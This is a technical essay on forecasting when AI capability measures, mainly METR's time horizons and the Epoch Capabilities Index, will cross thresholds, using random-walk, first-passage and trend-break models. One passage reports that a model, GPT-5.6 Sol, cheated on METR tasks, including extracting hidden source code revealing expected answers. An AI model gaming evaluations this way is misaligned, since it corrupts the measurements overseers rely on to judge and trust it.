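The drift might be more stable if the forecaster measured progress against effort instead of time. Theodore Wright proposed such a relationship for aircraft in 1936, with unit cost falling by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) repeated the hindcasts for 51 products, using cumulative production in place of time.

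Forecasts based on production were only slightly better than those based on time, even though the researchers supplied the true future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. This is because production of most of these goods grew exponentially, and cumulative production grew even more smoothly, since adding up many years evens out the good and bad ones. Lafond and colleagues calculate that if production grows by 10% a year, the yearly growth of cumulative production has only about 5% of the variance of the yearly growth of production. Forecasting from cumulative production is therefore almost the same as forecasting from time. For solar panels, the production method predicted a yearly fall in log price of 0.1209, and the time method predicted 0.1213.

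Under their error formula, the choice matters when production growth departs from its past rate. The formula replaces τ²/m with the square of the total future growth in log production, divided by the sum of the squared past yearly growth rates. This equals τ²/m if production keeps growing at its past rate. If production grows twice as fast, the term is four times as large, because the forecaster is using the estimated relationship over a wider range. For AI, the equivalent would be to measure progress against computing power or research effort. This would add little while those inputs grow steadily, but it would let the forecast respond if their growth changed. It would also require a separate forecast of the inputs and the assumption that they cause the progress. Lafond and colleagues stress that a correlation between production and cost does not establish causation.

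### From uncertain drift to late crossings

Farmer and Lafond forecast a technology's cost on a given date. In one example, a competitor to solar panels starts at a third of their price and on average gets no cheaper. The chance that solar is the cheaper of the two reaches 50% after about 11 years, but these chances for individual dates do not yet give a distribution of crossing dates.

To get one, the forecaster can take the inverse Gaussian density for a known drift, which Mazzolo (2023), in *First-passage time distribution of a Brownian motion*, traces back to Erwin Schrödinger in 1915, and average it over the possible drifts. Drift is positive here when capability rises. Suppose the forecaster's uncertainty about it is normal, with mean M and standard deviation s. For a fixed time t, the exponential part of the known-drift density is a bell curve in μ, centred on a/t with variance σ²/t.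 Averaging it over the normal distribution gives another bell curve, with variance s² + σ²/t. After simplifying, the density of crossing times is:

f(t) = a/√(2πt³(σ² + s²t)) × exp(−(a − Mt)²/(2t(σ² + s²t)))

If s is zero, this reduces to the inverse Gaussian density. If s² = σ²/m, the expression t(σ² + s²t) is the forecast variance from the previous derivation.

The right tail depends on less than the full formula. For any smooth distribution of drifts with density π(μ), the same averaging gives f(t) = (a/t²) × q(a/t), where q is the density of the drift plus a Gaussian error of variance σ²/t. As t grows, that error vanishes and a/t approaches zero, so q(a/t) approaches π(0), the probability density at zero drift. The density of crossing times therefore approaches aπ(0)/t². Adding this up over all times after t gives the chance of a finite crossing later than t:

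P(t < crossing time < ∞) ≈ aπ(0)/t

This tail follows a power law and does not depend on σ. Without noise, a path with drift μ crosses at time a/μ, so it crosses later than t only if its drift is between 0 and a/t. For large t, the probability of a drift in that range is aπ(0)/t. Noise widens the range of drifts that can lead to a crossing after t, but it also makes each of those paths more likely to have crossed earlier by chance, and the two effects cancel.

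In the running example, the distance a is 3.8 doublings and σ is 1. If the drift has a mean of 3 doublings a year and a standard deviation of 1.5, its density at zero is 0.036, so aπ(0) is 0.137. The table compares this forecast with the earlier one, in which the drift was exactly 3.

| Years from February 2026 | Not crossed, drift known | Not crossed, drift uncertain | Of these, crosses later | aπ(0)/t |
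|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3% | 23% | 21% | 6.8% |
| 5 | one in ten million | 6.6% | 4.7% | 2.7% |
| 10 | effectively zero | 3.7% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 20 | effectively zero | 2.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 50 | effectively zero | 2.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The approximation is too low in the early years but close after 20 years. It is too low early on because a path that takes five years to cross typically has a drift near 0.8 doublings a year, where the probability density is higher than at zero drift. Doubling σ to 2 leaves the chance of a crossing after more than 50 years at 0.3%.

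There is also a 1.9% chance that the threshold is never crossed. The drift has a 2.3% chance of being negative, but 0.4 percentage points of that come from paths that still cross by luck. There is therefore no date by which the probability of crossing reaches 99%. Even among the paths that do cross, the mean wait is infinite.

The median stays at 1.21 years, or April 2027, because fast drifts bring some crossings forward while slow ones delay others. The 5% date moves from November to September 2026, and the 95% date moves from January 2028 to September 2032.

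All of these tail figures depend on the standard deviation of 1.5, which is much larger than sampling error alone would justify. With σ at one doubling, a six-year record gives the drift a standard error of only 0.41, and using that value would make aπ(0) less than one in a hundred billion. A standard deviation of 1.5 is closer to the gap between the two trends mentioned earlier, 1.7 and 3 doublings a year, and represents doubt about which drift will apply in future.

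Uncertainty about the noise also matters, although the noise itself cancels. Suppose a forecaster has only five yearly changes, with an average of 3 doublings and an estimated σ of 1. If the forecaster treats that σ as exact, the drift has a normal distribution and aπ(0) is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If they allow for the error in σ, the drift has a Student t distribution, which has thicker tails, and aπ(0) is 0.006, about ten million times larger.

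Engineers have also used random drifts to model wear. *Boundary crossing probabilities for diffusions with piecewise linear drifts* (2012) mentions a model of equipment failure in which drift and noise are both random. A manufacturer can measure how much the drift varies by watching many units wear out, but an AI forecaster has only one path to observe and must rely partly on judgement to set the spread of possible drifts, especially the probability density at zero drift.

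### The same tail from an unknown chance of success

A slow tail can also arise without any measurements of progress. Suppose the chance p of reaching some goal is the same every year but unknown, and every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset. The chance of not reaching the goal in the first n years is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over these values, which is 1/(n + 1). A run of n failures is likely only if p is below about 1/n, just as a threshold is likely to remain uncrossed for a very long time only if the drift is near zero.

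Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of success in the next year after n years of failure is 1/(n + 2). *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. With 64 years of failure since the field was founded in 1956, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

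Davidson rejects that figure because the rule starts with absurdly high odds. In 1956, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of being developed in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. He replaces the uniform distribution with one that has two adjustable inputs. The first-trial probability is the chance of success in the first year. The number of virtual successes determines how slowly the forecaster lowers that estimate as failures accumulate.

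To estimate the first-trial probability, Davidson considers how often ambitious research fields reach their goals, how often technology transforms work and how long mathematicians take to settle well-known conjectures. He calls these arguments fairly weak and settles on roughly 1/300, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. With one virtual success, the chance that AGI has not arrived after n years is 299/(299 + n). Given 64 failures, this implies a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 27% chance that AGI will still not exist a thousand years after 2020.

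The number of virtual successes sets the exponent of the tail. With one virtual success, the chance of seeing no success in n trials eventually falls as 1/n, and with half of one it falls as 1/√n. If the forecaster knows p, the chance of success per trial, exactly, which corresponds to infinitely many virtual successes, the tail is exponential. Davidson objects to an exponential tail because a forecaster who starts with a yearly chance of 1/300 would still believe in it after 10,000 years of failure. He prefers between a half and one virtual success, mainly because of how much he thinks a given run of failures should change the estimate. He also prefers the probability density to rise as p approaches zero, but gives this little weight.

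Davidson's results also depend on what counts as a trial. The central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8% if each trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total research effort so far, and to 15% if each is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. Lafond and colleagues found little difference between using time and using production because production had grown steadily, while Davidson found a large difference because he expected AI's inputs to grow unusually fast, so that many trials would occur within a few years. His overall estimate of 8% combines these versions and starts with a 10% weight on AGI being impossible, which serves as a chance that the threshold is never crossed.

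This approach ignores any progress short of the goal. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explanation of the report by a research organisation that tracks AI trends, lists this among the framework's weaknesses and adds that the framework makes little sense when the forecaster knows what fraction of the way has been covered. A time horizon that rises from seconds to hours is evidence of partial progress. A random walk uses that evidence, but Davidson's calculation would give the same result if the horizon had never moved.

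### Whether near-zero drift is credible for AI

For this reason, Davidson's case for taking tiny values of p seriously doesn't apply directly to the drift of a measured quantity. A critic could argue that giving noticeable probability to near-zero drift ignores the data. Kwa and colleagues found 1.7 doublings a year over about six years, and with noise of one doubling a year, zero is more than four standard errors below that. On that view, the long tail comes from a bell curve chosen for convenience that extends past zero, and a forecaster should cut it off.

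A record constrains the past drift, but the forecast depends on the future drift, which could fall far below anything in the record if, for example, spending on computing power stopped growing. The history of other technologies is of limited help in judging how likely that is. Coal's price has had no clear trend in 150 years, and the cost of nuclear electricity rose, but the 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped also include crude oil, sugar and maize, which are poor comparisons for AI. Technologies that improved quickly and then stalled are more relevant, but Farmer and Lafond's selection tended to remove them.

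Davidson defends the slow tail by arguing that once a goal has taken far longer than expected, the failures so far are the main evidence about its difficulty. The running example shows the same effect. At the outset, the chance that the drift is below half a doubling a year is 4.8%. If ten years pass without a crossing, that chance rises to 90%, because nearly all the faster paths would have crossed by then. Near-zero drift can therefore be unlikely at the outset and still account for most of the tail.

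Ruling out every drift below half a doubling a year shrinks that tail considerably. The chance that the threshold is still uncrossed falls from 6.6% to 2.5% after five years, and from 3.7% to 0.4% after ten. The median crossing time moves by only about two weeks. Ruling out only negative drifts roughly halves the tail but leaves it proportional to 1/t, because small positive drifts remain.

It is harder to defend the assumption that the drift, once drawn, never changes. A path with a drift of 0.1 doublings a year keeps it for centuries, whatever happens to investment or ideas. If the drift instead varied around a positive long-run average, slow periods would end and would act like extra correlated noise. If the forecaster knew that average, the far tail would be exponential again. It would return to 1/t only if the forecaster also gave some probability density to a long-run average of zero.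 A growth rate that changes over time can therefore make very late crossings less likely than an unknown constant rate does.

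## METR's time-horizon trend

Most of the drifts used so far come from METR's time-horizon record, in which the horizon doubles every four or seven months, depending largely on which years the forecaster includes. METR estimates these doubling times by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. The line has constant drift and no process noise, so an unusually strong AI system is treated as a temporary deviation, unlike in Farmer and Lafond's random walk.

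### From task results to a horizon

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks while being timed, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts for the original 170 tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. If a task has no usable human time, METR uses an expert's estimate. According to Fithian and Drew Nguyen, this is the case for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite METR introduced in January 2026.

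Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to each system's results. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is:

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The chance of success is 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how fast the chance falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, h is 12 hours, and the figures in METR's note on modelling assumptions imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which makes β about 0.6. The curve is shallow, with the chance of success falling only from 60% on a six-hour task to 40% on a 24-hour task. Small changes in the results can therefore move the 50% horizon by several hours.

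The 50% success rate comes largely from differences between tasks, and only partly from chance variation between attempts at the same task. For example, METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A system's horizon therefore depends heavily on which tasks METR includes.

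### The trend line and its interval

METR plots each frontier system's time horizon against its release date and fits a line by least squares. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. Their extended line reached 167 hours in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. A line fitted only to systems from 2024 and 2025 gave a 50% probability of crossing that threshold in late 2026 or 2027, but the researchers had little confidence in it because it used only seven systems.

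The interval for the doubling time comes from a bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by resampling the existing data. Each of 10,000 rounds draws task families at random, with repetition, then tasks within those families and attempts at those tasks, and recalculates the horizons and the trend line. The interval therefore reflects uncertainty from the choice of tasks and from chance variation between attempts. In a separate sensitivity analysis of the crossing date, Kwa and colleagues also varied the set of AI systems, the weighting of tasks and the human completion times. They did not include possible future changes in the trend or doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, and said these two sources account for most of their uncertainty.

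The bootstrap gives the forecast a very thin right tail. Its interval corresponds to a drift of 1.5 to 2.2 doublings a year. If we treat the drift as normally distributed, zero is about ten standard errors below the centre, so the 1/t tail that an uncertain drift produces almost disappears.

METR also doesn't allow for a ceiling in its trend. It explains on its tracker that a curve that levels off fits the data poorly because they show no slowdown, and that small differences in the data would produce wildly different ceilings. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from these data, but there is still an unknown chance that AI never crosses a given threshold.

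### Which years to fit

With its new suite, METR (2026) reported doubling times for three periods. The table applies them to the running example, which needs 3.8 doublings from early February 2026. The last column adds process noise of one doubling a year, as in the earlier examples.

| Systems released since | Doubling time | Wait without noise | Date without noise | Median date with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
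| 2019 | 196.5 days | 747 days | February 2028 | January 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 497 days | June 2027 | May 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 337 days | January 2027 | December 2026 |

The choice of starting year moves the median by just over a year. By comparison, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives waits of 407 to 612 days, a range of less than seven months. That range is too narrow for a forecast because it leaves out future shocks. With the drift since 2023 treated as exact and process noise added, the middle 90% of waits runs from 290 to 780 days.

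Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts support estimating the trend from the longest available record, but if growth sped up around 2024, including older systems makes the estimate of current growth too low. METR's data cover too few frontier systems to test for such a change, and the Epoch Capabilities Index provides a better record for this test.

Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to those for the two shorter periods than to the one for the full record. In METR's note on the measure's limitations, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the paper appeared, a doubling time of about three and a half months. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will build their own software, fitted METR's record up to April 2026 and found a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with a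 95% interval of 102 to 154. Newsroom America reports a similar figure of four months for METR's November update. These estimates share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

Malo and colleagues followed METR in leaving out systems with a horizon above 16 hours. This rule can bias the slope downwards. If two systems have a true horizon of 15 hours but are measured at 12 and 19, the rule keeps the underestimate and drops the overestimate.

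A forecaster who can't choose between the periods can combine them. With a weight of one third on each drift and the same process noise as before, the median date for the running example is May 2027, with a 5% chance of a crossing by October 2026 and a 95% chance by the start of December 2028. If the forecaster used only the drift since 2023, the 95% date would be in March 2028. The combined forecast still assumes that one of the three past growth rates will continue.

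The slope can also change when the period is fixed. When METR replaced its 170-task suite, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which brings the crossing in the running example forward by more than four months. The two estimates use slightly different sets of AI systems, but METR attributes the change to the re-estimated horizons. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

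The revision also shows that Kwa and colleagues can't always rely on shared errors to cancel out of the slope. A weak system's horizon depends mostly on short tasks and a strong system's on long ones, so a change in the mix of tasks can move the two ends of the trend line in opposite directions.

### Errors in the curve and the human times

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the success curves. Its software penalised steep slopes, a form of regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting sparse data too closely. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong systems. Removing it cut recent horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at the rate since 2023. The January doubling times predate the correction, but Malo and colleagues found a doubling time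 of 129 days in the later record, which suggests that the correction had little effect on the trend's slope.

The shape of the logistic curve causes a larger problem. AI systems sometimes fail very easy tasks, and a steep curve assigns almost no probability to such failures. They therefore make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon of a system near the top of the suite. METR tested the effect by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its record.

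METR then tried other curves. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. To compare the curves, METR left out one task family at a time and predicted its results from the rest. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI system made the best predictions, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each system adds more noise than information.

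The human times are also unreliable, and METR's confidence intervals don't account for this error. Only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more have measured human times. METR estimates that 80% of experts' time estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. A contributor of one task complains in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 for the hard one.

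Random errors in the human times make the strongest systems seem to handle longer tasks than they really do, because the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates. METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to no noise. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. At the growth rate since 2023, a 36% reduction would delay the crossing by almost three months, and a 60% reduction by almost six.

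### How hard and how useful a 167-hour task is

METR's curve also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian and Nguyen found this to be wrong for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. They built two alternatives to a baseline, the common-slope logistic curve. The first uses a spline, a flexible curve, to convert human time into difficulty for AI. The second also gives each task its own difficulty, so that two tasks of equal length can differ, and accounts for similarities within a task family and for how often repeated attempts agree. When one system attempted a task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, while the baseline predicts about 60%.

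To compare the three models, Fithian and Nguyen divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. They calculated 12 scores by combining four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks, and both alternatives beat the baseline on all 12. Much of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era, because the baseline's assumption fails at those lengths. Some of their new horizon estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. The three models give nearly the same results for the strongest systems, which are where a forecast starts.

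Fithian and Nguyen do not challenge the exponential trend. Their second model also gives each system an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into hours. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly match METR's published horizons. METR's trend line may therefore track ability well even where its conversion into hours is wrong.

The conversion still matters for forecasting when the horizon will reach 167 hours. Fithian and Nguyen warn that the rise in difficulty could flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours, the limit of the January suite. In the running example, the horizon must grow by 1.3 doublings to reach 30 hours and by another 2.5 to reach 167. At the rate since 2023, the whole wait would be 173 days if difficulty stopped rising at 30 hours, and 821 days if each further doubling were twice as hard as the earlier ones. The usual assumption, that every doubling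 is equally hard, gives 497 days.

*Against the METR graph*, a critique in the AI newsletter Transformer, objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic. Kwa and colleagues had already found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks than on clean ones of the same length, but improved at similar rates on both. This suggests that the trend's slope applies to real work better than its level does.

The measured horizons could be very inaccurate, though. On a few problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and AI performance was consistent with the contractors' times. If the same ratio held for longer work, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would be between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours in maintainers' time. AI would then reach a threshold of 167 maintainer hours 10 to 18 months later, at the rate of growth since 2023.

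Requiring greater reliability also delays the crossing. According to Malo and colleagues, the highest horizon in METR's record by May 2026 was 17.4 hours at a 50% success rate, but the same system's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours. The gap is 2.5 doublings. Kwa and colleagues found nearly the same doubling time at both success rates, so a 167-hour horizon at 80% would arrive almost 11 months after one at 50%.

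### When the starting level is out of range

The system with the 17.4-hour horizon was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR gave the estimate a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours and, at the same time, added the warning about values above 16 hours to its tracker.

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, but left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

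The next table shows how long the time horizon would take to grow from each estimate to 167 hours at the rate since 2023, without process noise. Each wait begins on that system's own starting date.

| Estimate | 50% horizon (95% interval) | Wait from the central estimate | Wait across the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.4 hours (8.5–55) | 427 days | 210 to 562 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours (5–40) | 508 days | 270 to 662 days |
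| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating discarded | 71 hours (13–11,400) | 161 days | already crossed to 482 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | already crossed | no interval |

Kwa and colleagues argued that errors in a system's estimated time horizon affect the forecast much less than errors in the estimated growth rate. Their example was OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes and was about eight doublings from the threshold. Halving its horizon would delay the crossing by 0.6 years, whereas doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. The argument weakens as systems approach the threshold, because an error of one doubling becomes a larger share of the remaining distance. That share is about an eighth for o1 but more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.6. Errors in the horizon estimates have also grown as AI systems have approached the limit of the task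 suite.

In a first-passage forecast, uncertainty about the starting level most affects the probability of an early crossing. With a drift of three doublings a year and noise of one, the running example has a 2% chance of crossing by early October 2026 if the starting level is exactly 12 hours. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.95 doublings. Including that uncertainty raises the chance to 9%. The median crossing date barely changes because the true level is as likely to be below 12 hours as above it.

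If the interval for the starting level extends past the threshold, the forecast must also include a chance that the crossing has already happened. For GPT-5.6 Sol with cheating discarded, the interval extends much further above 71 hours than below it. Fitting half a bell curve to each side on the logarithmic scale gives a 37% chance that the model was already above 167 hours. Changing the drift can't remove that probability, and a forecast that starts every path at 71 hours would leave it out. The 37% is only as reliable as the interval, which METR doesn't trust.

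Such wide intervals also make it hard to tell which growth rate is right. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the three doubling times in METR's January table imply a frontier time horizon of 20, 25 or 36 hours by the time of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. All three fall inside the model's interval, whether METR counts cheating as failure or discards it. The new measurement therefore does little to narrow the range of crossing dates, which is more than a year wide.

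METR relied partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art. This is a reasonable way to estimate the level of a system that METR cannot measure well, but an estimate that relies on the trend can't be used as evidence that the trend has continued.

A forecast on a different set of tasks has already proved far too low. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the time horizons of AI systems when they don't write out intermediate reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, they estimated that the horizon of GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model, was between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Even 8 minutes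 exceeds their forecast for 2028, but they can't say precisely how far off the forecast was because GPT-6 Astra is near the limit of what this suite can measure too.

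## The Epoch Capabilities Index and changes in the rate of growth

The inverse Gaussian model, Farmer and Lafond's random walk and METR's trend line all assume that progress has a constant drift. Testing that assumption requires a long record, which few measures of AI provide. According to Epoch AI, most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so it can compare AI systems that never took the same test. The best score on the index appears to have started rising almost twice as fast in 2024.

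### What a point on the index means

The method comes from Item Response Theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each AI system a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a system on a benchmark is:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty. METR fits the same type of curve but bases difficulty on how long a task takes people. Epoch estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from the scores alone. If several systems have been tested on the same two benchmarks, their scores indicate which is harder. A chain of these overlaps links the oldest benchmarks to the newest. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks in the index.

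The effect of one index point on a system's expected benchmark score depends on the benchmark's slope. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. When a system rises from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Each extra point multiplies the odds of success by 1.08 on WeirdML and 1.23 on ARC-AGI.

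The index's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150. Growth between those two releases is therefore 17.7 points a year by definition, and this rate is informative only when compared with the rate in other periods. A threshold of 180 is best read relative to these two models, as one and a half times as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

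According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, five points on the index corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, 15 points a year is three doublings a year, which is the drift in the running example.

### The break of April 2024

The evidence for a change of rate comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch extended the index back to December 2021 and, from 149 AI systems up to December 2025, kept only the 17 that set a new record. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a break date, trying 5,000 possible dates and choosing the one with the smallest squared errors.

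The change in growth rate fits best at 8 April 2024. The record score on the index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.85, which Epoch's summary rounds to a 90% acceleration. A similar fit to METR's time horizons gave a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch compared the two models using AIC and BIC, scores that penalise extra parameters and are better when lower. The two-line model scored 43.6 on AIC, against 48.8 for the one-line model, and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC. These differences favour the two-line model by a factor of 13.5 on AIC and 5.7 on BIC. Epoch also drew 2,000 random resamples of the record-setting systems, and the two-line model had the lower AIC in 90% of them and the lower BIC in about 80%.

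The size and date of the break are less certain than its existence. Resampling the whole dataset gave 90% intervals of 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier rate, 13 to 18 for the later rate, and 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one. The interval for the date was March 2023 to August 2024.

These tests treat each system's distance from the line as an independent error, which is a problem for first-passage forecasts because errors accumulate in a random walk. A run of random gains then looks like a steeper slope, even if the drift never changed. If the process noise were 3 points a year, the difference in average growth between two neighbouring periods as long as Epoch's would have a standard deviation of about 3 points a year by chance alone. The observed gap of 7.1 is 2.3 times that, which is suggestive but much weaker evidence than the fit implies. If the noise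 were 5 points a year, the gap would be only 1.4 standard deviations. Searching for the best date also makes a large gap more likely to appear by chance.

Later data support a real change in the rate of growth. The record score on Epoch's index rose by 7.4 points between December 2025 and June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year. At the old rate, it would have risen by 4.1 points.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a test closer to real forecasting. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each record, predicted the rest, then added one more system and repeated the process. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The four records were the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, a combined mathematics score and an index built from WeirdML.

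On the first three measures, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in September 2024. Their scores jumped once and then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data can't distinguish a sudden break from gradual acceleration. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not trained heavily for that setting, but it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

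Epoch AI updated the two lines in September 2026 and found growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. In mid-September 2024, the reasoning line was 4.7 points higher than the other, equal to four months of progress at the reasoning models' rate. Such a jump brings every later crossing forward by a fixed amount, while a faster slope brings crossings forward by more the further away the threshold is.

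### From 167 to 180

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on the index in September 2026, 13 points below a threshold of 180. Ignoring noise, growth of 15 points a year would close that gap in 0.87 years, in July 2027. If that rate is 90% faster than the rate before the break, the earlier rate was 7.9 points a year, and closing the gap at that rate would take 1.65 years, until April 2028. Epoch's fitted slope of 8.3 points a year gives 1.56 years.

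The choice between a random walk and a trend line also changes the forecast date. In early September, Epoch's trend line for reasoning models was at 165.3, almost two points below GPT-6 Astra's score. A random walk forecast starts from Astra's score and, at the line's slope of 14.2 points a year, reaches 180 in early August 2027. The trend line reaches 180 six weeks later.

A reasonable starting assumption for process noise is 3 points a year. The record-setting reasoning models lie about one point from their line on average, and a random walk with noise of 3 would scatter that much around its own best-fitting line. Some of the scatter must be measurement error, so the true noise is probably lower. With a drift of 15 and noise of 3, the inverse Gaussian formula gives a median crossing date of July 2027 and a 90% interval from April to November.

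That interval is seven months wide and assumes that the drift will stay at 15. In April 2026, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, put about a 19% chance on a score of 180 or higher by the end of the year (*What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*). Epoch's trend was then at about 160, so reaching 180 would have taken growth of nearly 30 points a year. With a constant drift of 15 and noise of 3, the probability of that is about one in ten thousand. Careless trading may explain some of the gap, but traders could also reasonably have expected another break or a revision of the index.

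### Four ways for the drift to change

The simplest approach is to treat April 2024 as a single break, discard the earlier data, and assume that the drift since then will last. This leaves only 2.4 years of data, so by Farmer and Lafond's formula, the error in the estimated drift adds σ²t²/2.4 to the variance of the level after t years. At Epoch's interval of 13 to 18 points a year, the index would cross the threshold between May and September 2027 if there were no noise.

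A forecaster who accepts one break has little reason to rule out another. In a model with random future breaks, a break is equally likely every year, and after each one the drift takes a new value drawn from some distribution. One break in the 4.7 years from December 2021 to August 2026 suggests a rate of about 0.2 a year, which implies a 16% chance of a break before the index reaches 180. If the new drift can be zero or negative, one long stall is enough to prevent a crossing. The chance that a stall lasts longer than t years falls as e^(−0.2t), so the right tail of the distribution of crossing dates is exponential but halves no faster than once every three and a half years. If new drifts are normally distributed with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 7, the chance that the index is still below 180 after five years is about 0.2%, compared with effectively zero under constant drift.

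The drift may also vary continuously and revert to a mean. One reason to expect this is that bursts of spending end. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, warns that a strong result on agentic tasks was a single data point, and that an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute might explain it. Suppose random shocks with a yearly standard deviation of η hit the drift, and deviations from the long-run average die away at a rate κ. Over long periods the level then behaves like an ordinary random walk with that average as its drift and a yearly variance of:

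σ² + η²/κ²

Mean reversion restores an exponential tail because deviations in growth die away, so growth in one decade contains almost no information about growth in the next. To stay below the threshold, the index must grow exceptionally slowly in every decade, and the probabilities multiply. With σ = 3, η = 5 and deviations that halve every 1.4 years (κ = 0.5), the variance is 109 instead of 9. If long-run growth averages 15 points a year, the probability that the threshold has not yet been crossed eventually falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Under constant drift with the same σ, the tail is also exponential but far thinner, with the probability falling by a factor of over 200,000 a year.

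The remaining treatment lets the drift wander without limit, as a random walk in its own right. Each shock to the drift is permanent. A shock that arrives u years from now affects growth for the remaining t − u years, so it moves the final level by t − u times its size. Adding up the variances of these contributions gives η²t³/3, and the process noise adds its usual amount:

variance = σ²t + η²t³/3

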